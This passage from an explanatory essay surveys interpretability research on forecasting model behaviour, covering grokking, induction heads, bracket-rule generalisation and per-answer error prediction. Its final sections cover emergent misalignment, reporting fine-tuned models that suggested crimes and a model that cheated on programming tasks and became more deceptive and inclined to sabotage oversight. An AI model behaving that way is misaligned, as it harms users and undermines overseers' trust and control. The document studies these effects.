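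The second behaviour was *semi-grokking*, in which a network reaches only middling accuracy on the test sums. This might happen near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient and a network could end up with a mixture of them. The researchers trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 sums. At least six clearly ended training at middling accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and the researchers guess that many of the six would also have generalised fully with more training.

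Ungrokking is much stronger evidence for the theory than semi-grokking. The theory also allowed for networks near the critical dataset size to settle on one circuit or the other, so Varma and colleagues could have kept it even if semi-grokking had never appeared. They write that semi-grokking is "not strictly implied by our theory". Ungrokking followed more directly from the theory, with three details that could each have been wrong: test accuracy drops sharply, removing examples is enough to cause the drop, and the strength of weight decay doesn't matter. The main gap is that the theory doesn't give the critical size, which the researchers had to estimate from experiments. It also doesn't explain why the time to grok rises so steeply as the dataset shrinks.

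Grokking also sometimes occurs without weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may have a similar preference for small weights even without an explicit penalty. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) propose that grokking occurs because training and test errors depend differently on the size of the weights. They used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules and to eliminate it in arithmetic tasks. Varma and colleagues regard it as compatible with their own theory, because very large starting weights are one reason a network might be slow to reach a solution that generalises.

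The theory is harder to apply to a language model. Grokking is sudden in these small tasks because there are only two groups of circuits, with nothing in between. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these probably differ widely in how efficient they are and how quickly they are learned. Varma and colleagues expect the general ideas to still apply, but with so many circuits there may be no single crossover.

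### Does the same algorithm recur?

If every network that learned modular addition used rotation, researchers would at least know what to look for in the next one. Chughtai and colleagues' four networks partly support this. The rotation account explained at least 95% of the variation in each network's scores, although the frequencies differed between networks and depended on chance. The researchers also extended the account to other systems of operations that can be combined, such as the ways of rearranging five objects.

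Even the general method can vary. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) compares two ways of using the same circles. The "clock" is the algorithm above, which multiplies cosines and sines to add the angles. The "pizza" starts by averaging the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and the point halfway between 12 and 2 lies in the direction of 1. Both pairs add up to 2, and 7 and 1 are at opposite ends of the same line through the centre. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line, like a cut across a pizza, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

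The two methods can fail on different inputs. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but they are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. The pizza method therefore can't determine the answer from this circle alone, but the clock method can. A 113-hour clock has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal, though a network can also use other circles. Two networks could therefore both have circular representations and excellent accuracy but make their occasional mistakes on different inputs.

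*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports rotation in three ordinary language models too. The researchers took the idea from Nanda and colleagues' small network. They found numbers arranged on a helix, which is like a circle stretched along a line, and argue that the models combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b. In one model, the feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the new helix, and later layers turn it into an answer. At some layers, a helix with nine adjustable numbers fitted the activations better than a general-purpose method with 27 dimensions.

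This is good evidence for universality, because researchers learned from the small network what to look for in much larger ones, where they could easily have found something else. But they can't predict when a model will learn an algorithm just from knowing which one it will probably learn.

### How an induction head works

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer to continue a repeated sequence. An example is the text "Neel Nanda gave a talk. Afterwards, Neel", where each word counts as one token.

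1. At the position of "Nanda", a head in an earlier layer looks back one place and adds to the residual stream the information that the previous token was "Neel".
2. At the second "Neel", the induction head looks for a position whose previous token was "Neel". It finds "Nanda", copies it and so makes "Nanda" more likely as the next token.

Nanda explains in his interview with The Inside View that the first step is necessary because each position provides its own key, and the key for "Nanda" initially contains nothing about the token next to it. An earlier layer has to add that information, so an ordinary transformer with one layer can't form induction heads in this way.

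After the circuit was discovered in two-layer transformers, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for it in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). Working out the circuit from the weights was too difficult in the larger models, so they used a behavioural test. They gave each model a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. They counted a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current token the first time and made that token more likely to be predicted next.

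They found such heads in every model with more than one layer, but the test can't establish that the heads all work in the same way. GPT-2 seems to have a second method, in which an earlier head finds the previous "Neel" and copies its *position* to the current token, and the induction head then attends to the token after that position. The evidence that induction heads are universal is stronger for their behavior than for their mechanism.

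### The jump in training

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context to use. Olsson and colleagues measured this benefit by comparing a model's error on the 500th token with its error on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error. It then rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats and stayed near that value for the rest of training, whatever the model's size. With a difference of 0.4 nats, the probability a model gives the correct token is typically about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

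Induction heads formed in the same period, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training (1 to 3 billion in the smaller models). The one-layer model had neither induction heads nor the jump. The change made a visible bump in the curve of the model's overall error, whereas the effect of learning arithmetic, for example, would be far too small to notice.

The models' new mistakes also suggest that induction heads had formed. The opening of the first Harry Potter book mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before it mentions "Mrs Potter". After the jump, a model was better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because it now predicted "Dursley" again. An induction head would produce that error, but a general improvement in the use of context wouldn't obviously do so.

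Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that the jump and the induction heads have a common cause. The model may be learning at that point to combine heads from different layers, with induction heads as only one of the results. In their small models without feed-forward blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from context. They had no such results for their full-scale models, and had only about 15 saved copies of each from all of training. Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a finished model also can't show that the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

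A change to the architecture gave stronger evidence. Induction heads need two layers only because a token's key lacks information about the previous token. Olsson and colleagues supplied it by mixing neighbouring keys:

new key = s × this token's key + (1 − s) × the previous token's key

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. If induction heads cause the jump, it should now occur in one-layer models and might come earlier in deeper ones. The one-layer model did show this jump in its use of context, and the jump came sooner in the two-layer model than in an unmodified one.

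Unlike most results about circuits, this was a prediction about networks that nobody had trained yet. It followed from the mechanism and could easily have failed. It covered whether the jump would occur and in what order, but not how many tokens it would take. The detailed results are only for models with one or two layers. Mixed keys also help a head recognise any pair of neighbouring tokens, so the experiment doesn't rule out other circuits that use the same information. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement, and warn against inferring too much about large models.

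### Learning from examples may depend on other heads

Researchers often use "in-context learning" to mean a model's use of earlier text, but they also use it more narrowly to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, given the prompt "hot, cold; tall, short; big,", the model should continue with "small". It can't copy the answer, because neither "big" nor "small" has occurred before, so it has to infer that the task is to give opposites.

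Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, which seem to carry information about what the task is. To find function vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the recorded output. A head scored high if this made the correct answer more likely.

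In 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, removing function vector heads reduced accuracy on such tasks much more than removing induction heads did. Removing induction heads also seemed to do some harm, but heads that score highly as induction heads tend to score fairly highly as function vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the strongest function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

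This contradicts Olsson and colleagues less than it may appear to. Using Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference between early and late tokens, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a large effect of induction heads, on artificial sequences of tokens. Without them, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Induction heads do seem to matter for continuing patterns, but Olsson and colleagues' evidence didn't establish the conclusion many people drew from it, that these heads account for most learning from examples in large models.

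In the Pythia models, a public family with copies saved throughout training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no function vector head became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler circuit helps a model learn the more complex one. Researchers could test this by suppressing induction heads during training.

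Someone extrapolating from the small models in 2022 would have correctly predicted that induction heads appear in larger ones, but would have misjudged how much these tasks depend on them, because that dependence changed with model size.

### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tried to date the change from settings that a developer chooses before training. They varied the batch size B (the number of passages a model reads before each update of its weights) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each passage), and arrived at

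tokens before induction heads form ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For a batch of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 46 million tokens, and for a batch of 512 such passages, about 407 million. With a larger batch, induction heads therefore form after more tokens but fewer updates. Varying the number of parameters from 50 million to 7 billion made no significant difference.

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values. But Aoyama and colleagues seem to have fitted the formula to the same finished runs, so the correlation measures how well it summarises those runs and doesn't show how well it would forecast a new one.

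Olsson and colleagues' small models allow a rough check of the formula. They were trained on about 128 passages of 8,192 tokens per update, for which the formula gives around 370 million tokens, but the jump came at 1 to 3 billion. The comparison isn't quite fair, because these passages were longer than those used to fit the formula, the formula estimates when induction heads *begin* to form, and Olsson and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the jump. Still, a developer relying on the formula would have expected the jump much too early.

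The training data also determines whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. Anyone could measure both quantities in a dataset before training on it.

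Such forecasts can easily go wrong. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads form more slowly when contexts are longer, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found that they form after fewer updates. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with earlier work, and suggest that a longer context provides more repetitions to learn from but also makes the right earlier token harder to find. The first effect seems to be stronger in ordinary text and the second in some artificial tasks, so a forecaster has to know which effect will be stronger in a new model.

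In this work, no one predicted a sudden change in a large model before it happened. Olsson and colleagues found the jump in models they had already trained, and confirmed their advance prediction only in very small ones. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with up to 350 million parameters, and examined saved copies of larger ones from completed runs.

Researchers could now make such a forecast for induction heads by publishing an expected token count before a large training run and comparing it with the result. This would be a good test of the formula, but an unusually easy case, because they already know which circuit to expect and how to detect it. For an ability that no model has shown yet, they would have no finished network from which to derive a progress measure and no earlier runs to fit a formula to.

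## Bracket strings: forecasting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Developers can test a finished model on as many familiar inputs as they like. But two models can agree on all of those inputs and still disagree on new ones, because more than one rule may fit everything they learned from. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to work out which rule a model had learned by examining its attention heads while it processed familiar inputs. (Victoria Li, the first author, is not the Li of the Othello experiments, though Martin Wattenberg worked on both studies.)

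### One string under two rules

The researchers trained small transformers to label strings of up to 40 round brackets as true or false. Under the *counting rule*, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The *nesting rule* also requires that, reading from the left, there are never more closing brackets than opening ones. Every true string in training satisfied both rules, like `(())`, and every false string broke both, like `()))`. A model could therefore label every training string correctly with either rule.

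The two rules give different answers for `())(()`:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string has three brackets of each kind, so it is true under the counting rule. By position 3, it has two closing brackets and only one opening bracket, so it is false under the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 strings of this type and scored the answers by the nesting rule. A model that always follows the nesting rule would therefore score 100%, and one that always follows the counting rule would score 0%.

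They trained 270 models with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, including none. They also varied the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Every model labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the new strings, 66 models scored exactly 0%, nearly all of them with one layer, while 28 scored at least 90% and many fell in between.

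Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting, but two-layer models towards nesting. Which rule is simpler seems to depend on the architecture, so someone who believed that training favours the simpler rule would have struggled to forecast this outcome.

### Finding the heads on familiar strings

Each model gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket. Li and colleagues examined how each head spread its attention from this marker over the string. They called a position a violation if there were more closing than opening brackets up to that point. In the table above, only position 3 is a violation.

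A head *tracks violations* on a string if a single attention cutoff separates the positions with violations from those without. For example, the familiar string `())(((` is false under both rules and has a violation only at position 3. If a head gives half its attention to position 3 and a tenth to each of the others, any cutoff between 0.1 and 0.5 works. The head would also qualify if it gave position 3 less attention than every other position. The researchers called a head *hierarchical* if it tracked violations on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

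This is a sensible sign to look for because a model that counts needs only the totals at the end of the string, while checking nesting depends on where violations occur. A model never has to track those positions during training, because the totals always give the right answer there.

Nearly all the models with hierarchical heads had at least one of two types of these heads. *Violation-detecting* heads always attend to violations. *Sign-matching* heads attend to positions of the same kind as the last one, so they attend to violations on `()))`, which ends in a violation, and to non-violations on `())(((`, which doesn't. Sign-matching heads were much more common, and 81% of the models with hierarchical heads had them but no violation-detecting heads.

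### How well the heads predicted the rule

The simplest forecast was that a model with a hierarchical head would nest, which the researchers defined as scoring above 50% on the new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head nested. Of all the nesting models, 68% had such a head, so the forecast missed about a third. The one-layer models had no hierarchical heads, and none learned to nest.

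The 96% makes the forecast look slightly better than it is, because two-layer models usually leaned towards nesting anyway, and only 2% clearly leaned towards counting. A better test is whether the heads help predict the behaviour of models that were not used to fit the forecast, and whether they add anything to what a developer already knows from the training settings.

Li and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. They first fitted forecasts on 150 random models and tested them on the other 120. They then made the test harder by holding out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay.

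| Information used for the forecast | Random held-out models | Models with an unseen combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A forecaster who knew only the models' settings did better than one who looked inside the models, as long as those settings were familiar. For new combinations, the settings were almost useless, but the heads still helped. The heads also helped to distinguish models that had the same depth and weight decay but behaved differently, so they add information that the settings don't. Forecasting for new combinations is harder, but it is closer to a developer's situation because a new model rarely repeats an old one's settings exactly. Still, an AUROC of 0.73 means ranking about one pair in four in the wrong order.

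The middle row uses 15 numbers that do not refer to nesting, such as the largest attention weight and how far along the string the attention is centred. They predicted behaviour at least as well as the interpretable heads, which is some evidence against the idea that understanding the heads made the forecast possible. However, a classifier has to learn how these numbers relate to behaviour from models whose behaviour on new strings is already known, whereas the head rule starts from a reason to expect nesting. The researchers had some help in formulating that rule, because they knew which two rules the test would separate.

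### Forming questions in English

The second experiment used 79 larger transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. They learned to turn statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" became "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and in training these were always the same word.

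The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" All 79 models handled familiar sentences perfectly but produced different results on sentences like this one. The models differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their data.

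Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that, just before the question began, put more than 20% of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary. A head had to do this in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found such heads in 59 models, 76% of which mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. Of all the models that mostly followed the rule, 85% had these heads.

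These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the main-clause rule. Forecasting that rule for every model would therefore have been right 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for forecasts based on the heads. The AUROC on held-out models was 0.76, so the heads are informative, but the practical gain is small.

There is also less reason to expect these heads to predict the main-clause rule than there was in the bracket case. In familiar sentences, the main clause's auxiliary is always also the first one, so a head that looks for the first auxiliary would pass the researchers' test. The correlation may still be useful, but a head's behaviour on familiar sentences can't establish that it does what its name suggests.

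### Removing a head can strengthen the rule

If a model applies the nesting rule by tracking violations, preventing it from tracking them should make it worse at nesting. To test this, Li and colleagues flattened the attention in every head of the bracket models, so that each head attended equally to all earlier tokens. Models with violation-detecting heads got worse on the new strings, but models with sign-matching heads got better, even though these heads also predicted nesting. Flattening one head at a time produced the same pattern, but weaker.

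A component can predict a behaviour that it works against. Fast cars tend to have large brakes, so you could make a reasonable guess about a car's top speed from its brakes, even though brakes slow cars down. Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching heads either develop as a side effect of learning to nest or malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

The result is limited because the researchers classified the heads for this comparison by their behaviour on the *new* strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. When the researchers grouped heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the forecast, flattening either type tended to reduce nesting. So the heads used for the forecast seem mostly to have supported the rule. In the question models, removing the predictive heads changed the average result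 by less than one percentage point.

These results would have been hard to predict from experiments on familiar strings. Flattening the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). The models may have had backup circuits that worked on familiar strings but not on new ones.

Biologists have had similar trouble with interventions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe experiments on a region of the zebra finch's brain. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts the bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage the singing recovers. The effect of an intervention depends on how the rest of the system responds, so an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what the component does.

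### Whether an explanation has to name causes

Many interpretability researchers regard interventions as the strongest test of an explanation. Li and colleagues challenge this by appealing to instrumentalism, the view in the philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations. Realists hold instead that successful theories describe things that really exist, such as quarks. Li and colleagues need only find traces of a nesting rule in a model's internals that let them predict its answers. They don't insist that the heads with those traces carry out the rule. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the work, had already argued that researchers could predict a model's behaviour on new inputs from observation alone.

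A realist could reply that the correlation needs explaining. If hierarchical heads and nesting go together in many separately trained models, something about training presumably connects them. Until we know what it is, we can't tell when the connection will break. For example, the training settings gave the best forecasts for familiar combinations but were nearly useless for new ones.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument without committing to realism. It distinguishes three levels of claim, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. The first is that certain activations are associated with refusal. The second is that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The third is that a particular change would have made the model refuse on a particular occasion when it complied.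 Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next.

On this view, nothing is wrong with Li and colleagues' forecast, since it needs only the first kind of claim. It would be a mistake to conclude that the heads implement nesting, but Li and colleagues don't conclude that. The realist's worry still applies to the next population of models. We can train some of them to find out whether the correlation holds there, but to know beforehand we need some account of why it held before.

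In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, the philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that looking inside language models is too fragile a way to establish whether they have anything like beliefs or desires, and that interpretability should start from behaviour. Li and colleagues take a more moderate position. They judge explanations by behaviour but still use the internals to predict it.

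### Predicting errors one answer at a time

A study of a much larger model suggests that internal causal mechanisms can help predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct and tried to predict whether each of its answers was correct.

One of Huang and colleagues' tasks is to complete texts like "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Anna gave a drink to". The right answer is Ben, the second name. Previous research suggested that models solve this by computing the position of the right name, and researchers can use interventions to find the part of the activation that stores this position. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works roughly as follows.

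1. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt, for example one with names from another language, and note whether it chooses the first name or the second.
2. Copy the position part of the activation into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Check how often the model now chooses the name in the same position as it did on the unfamiliar prompt. If it nearly always does, its original answer probably came from the usual mechanism and is likely to be right.

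The researchers compared this with the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gives to its own output, and with probes trained to recognise correct answers. They tried ten kinds of unfamiliar prompt across five tasks, and counterfactual simulation did best on eight. These are four of the ten, again measured by AUROC, which here is the chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one:

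| Change to the prompts | Confidence (best version) | Probe on the last token of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Different currency format in a price question | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Distracting text in multiple-choice questions | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Greater length in an instruction-following task | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

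The advantage was small for multiple-choice questions, where the researchers knew little about the mechanism beyond the shared format. Confidence did slightly better on familiar questions of this kind. The method therefore requires researchers to understand much of the mechanism already.

A strong causal effect also wasn't enough to make a variable a good predictor. Some representations in early layers reliably changed the model's answer when Huang and colleagues altered them, but did little to predict whether an answer was correct. The researchers suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether its answer is right or wrong. If it always identifies the names in the text, for example, checking that it has done so can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

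This fits with Li and colleagues' results better than the two papers' conclusions might suggest, because the papers make different comparisons. Li and colleagues compare models. Training produces both a model's heads and its rule, so a head can indicate the rule without carrying it out. Huang and colleagues compare inputs to the same model, so training is constant and a useful signal has to vary between inputs. The variables that the answer depends on are an obvious place to look for one.

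The two methods also differ in whether they need the unfamiliar prompts. Li and colleagues' head rule needs only familiar strings, so a developer could apply it before anyone had thought of a new one. Huang and colleagues have to run the model on each new prompt and then rerun it with the copied activations, so their method is more like an alarm for suspicious answers than a forecast of later behaviour. It could still be the more useful of the two, since using it on one model doesn't require training 269 others.

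### Whether looking inside beats simpler methods

An internal predictor is worth using only if it beats predictors that take less work, and other studies disagree about how often it does. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 image classifiers by their circuits. A model scored well if it used similar circuits for the same kind of object in different visual styles, such as photographs and sketches, and different circuits for different objects. The ranking's correlation with accuracy on unfamiliar styles was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard methods that compare activations. They also prove that their method will recover the right ranking with enough samples, but the proof assumes that models with higher accuracy have higher circuit scores, which only the experiments can establish.

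The evidence from language models is less encouraging. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's use of shared circuits helps predict whether it will get arithmetic right in different formats. But a simple measure of the model's uncertainty when it chooses an answer, which developers can calculate without finding any circuits, predicted this as well or better.

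In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a more open-ended test. They collected unexpected behaviour by language models, edited the prompts to find out what caused it, and asked AI agents to predict the results of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This is compatible with the results of Huang and colleagues, who chose tasks with partly known mechanisms, but developers are more likely to face the kind of behaviour that Karvonen and colleagues studied.

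### Three standards for an interpretation

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers could use interpretability to evaluate models if its claims met three standards. A claim is *falsifiable* if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is *reproducible* if researchers find the same mechanism across repeated runs and changes to the data. It is *predictive* if it specifies what should happen in untested conditions.

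Their main example resembles the bracket case. Suppose that every doctor in a translation system's training data is male, and a neuron in the system is active whenever it translates "doctor" with a masculine word. The neuron might represent the profession, in which case the system is biased, or it might represent the person's gender. Both interpretations fit all the familiar sentences, so repeating the experiment on those sentences can't show which is right, but they lead to different predictions for a sentence about a female doctor.

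Lee and colleagues judge four families of methods by these standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks designed to base their answers on concepts that experts have chosen. No family meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility partly because their features depend on both the training data and the random starting numbers.

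Attention patterns fail every standard, yet Li and colleagues used them to make a falsifiable forecast that held up on unseen models. The standards seem more useful for judging particular claims than whole families of methods. The claim "This head attends to violations, so the model will reject `())(()`" meets them much better than a picture of an attention pattern with a plausible explanation.

### Beyond two known rules

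Li and colleagues needed a population of models to establish that hierarchical heads are associated with nesting, and nobody trains hundreds of copies of a large language model. They also expect individual heads to matter less in larger models. Gurnee and colleagues' forecast about "@@" shows that one can sometimes predict a failure from a single large model, but making that forecast required a detailed study of one mechanism.

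The bracket researchers also knew in advance which two rules their models might learn, and could write strings on which those rules would give different answers. But 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay followed a third rule on the new strings. They judged each string by its first bracket alone, answering "true" if it was an opening one. They can't have been relying on this rule for familiar strings, because it would have given many wrong answers. The researchers suspect that it comes from a circuit left over from early training, which the models learned to override on familiar strings but not on new ones.

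Someone choosing between counting and nesting would have been wrong about all 18 of these models, and the models' accuracy on familiar strings did not reveal this. Li and colleagues discovered it from the models' answers to the test strings. A developer who doesn't know how new inputs will differ from the old ones can't run such a test.

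## Fine-tuning: forecasting a change of character from the training data

The researchers who studied brackets had finished models to examine, but a developer about to fine-tune a model has only the starting model and the training examples. Reading those examples can be a poor guide to how they will change the model. In the best-known case, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on insecure computer code.

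### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python and answers with security weaknesses. One would expect a model trained on this data to write insecure code, but the models also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In this work, a misaligned answer is roughly one that shows malice towards people or encourages illegal or unethical acts.

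How often a model gives misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misalignment in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 preregistered questions. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how such a model behaves in general. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model built for programming.

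Models trained on secure code showed no such change. Models trained on the same insecure code mostly didn't change either if the requests in the training data said the code was for a security course. The code in the answers was nearly identical with or without that context, so the code alone can't explain the result. The exchanges differ in what they imply about whoever is answering.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training a model on almost any bad advice could make it misaligned well beyond the subject of that advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the car-maintenance model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Every set of bad advice caused more misalignment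 than insecure code did, while correct advice in the same fields caused none. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

Developers have also caused side effects by accident. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dataset for teaching business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and that Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model.

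### What changed inside the models

To find out what fine-tuning had done to GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries on the model's activations. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same test questions and picked 1,000 directions whose activation had increased. They then added each direction to the original model's activations to see which made it misbehave.

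This left ten directions, the most powerful of which was called the "toxic persona". In ordinary internet text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other directions related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes such advice more probable, and one easy way to do that is to strengthen a character who would give it, which also strengthens the character's other habits. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers.

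This is an explanation after the fact. The researchers began with models they knew to be misaligned and searched for directions that controlled the misalignment, so it is not very surprising that they found some. Activation of the toxic persona direction also separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones, but the researchers had used some of those models to select the direction.

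Two of their results are closer to a forecast. In the first, they varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of fixed size. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the examples were bad for subtly wrong health advice, and once 75% were bad for insecure code. The toxic persona direction became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. In the second, the direction was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the misalignment test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

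A developer could use the direction as an early warning, but only after training a model and only if they knew which direction to watch. This was still a good result for sparse autoencoders, given their weaker record elsewhere.

Nadaf compared three public versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. The three models shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 in a control, so a direction found in one fine-tuned model may be useful for another.

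Nadaf also looked for this structure in the model before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. In each of four subject areas, Nadaf summarised the differences with four directions out of a possible 5,120. The directions for different subjects overlapped hundreds of times more than random directions would.

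Removing these directions from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is better evidence than results from directions found after training, because Nadaf chose these directions before the training they were supposed to affect. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the removal may have reduced misalignment only by preventing that learning. The results also come from a single model.

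### Turning a trait into a direction

Forecasting requires a direction found in the starting model and a way to compare it with data the model hasn't learned from yet. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues in a project with Anthropic, proposed both. Its method for finding the direction starts from a plain-language description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic".

1. Write contrasting instructions, some telling the model to show the trait and others telling it to do the opposite.
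2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which follows this protocol, uses 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, for 100 answers per trait.
3. Average the activations for each group of answers at some layer, and subtract one average from the other.

The result is the persona vector:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

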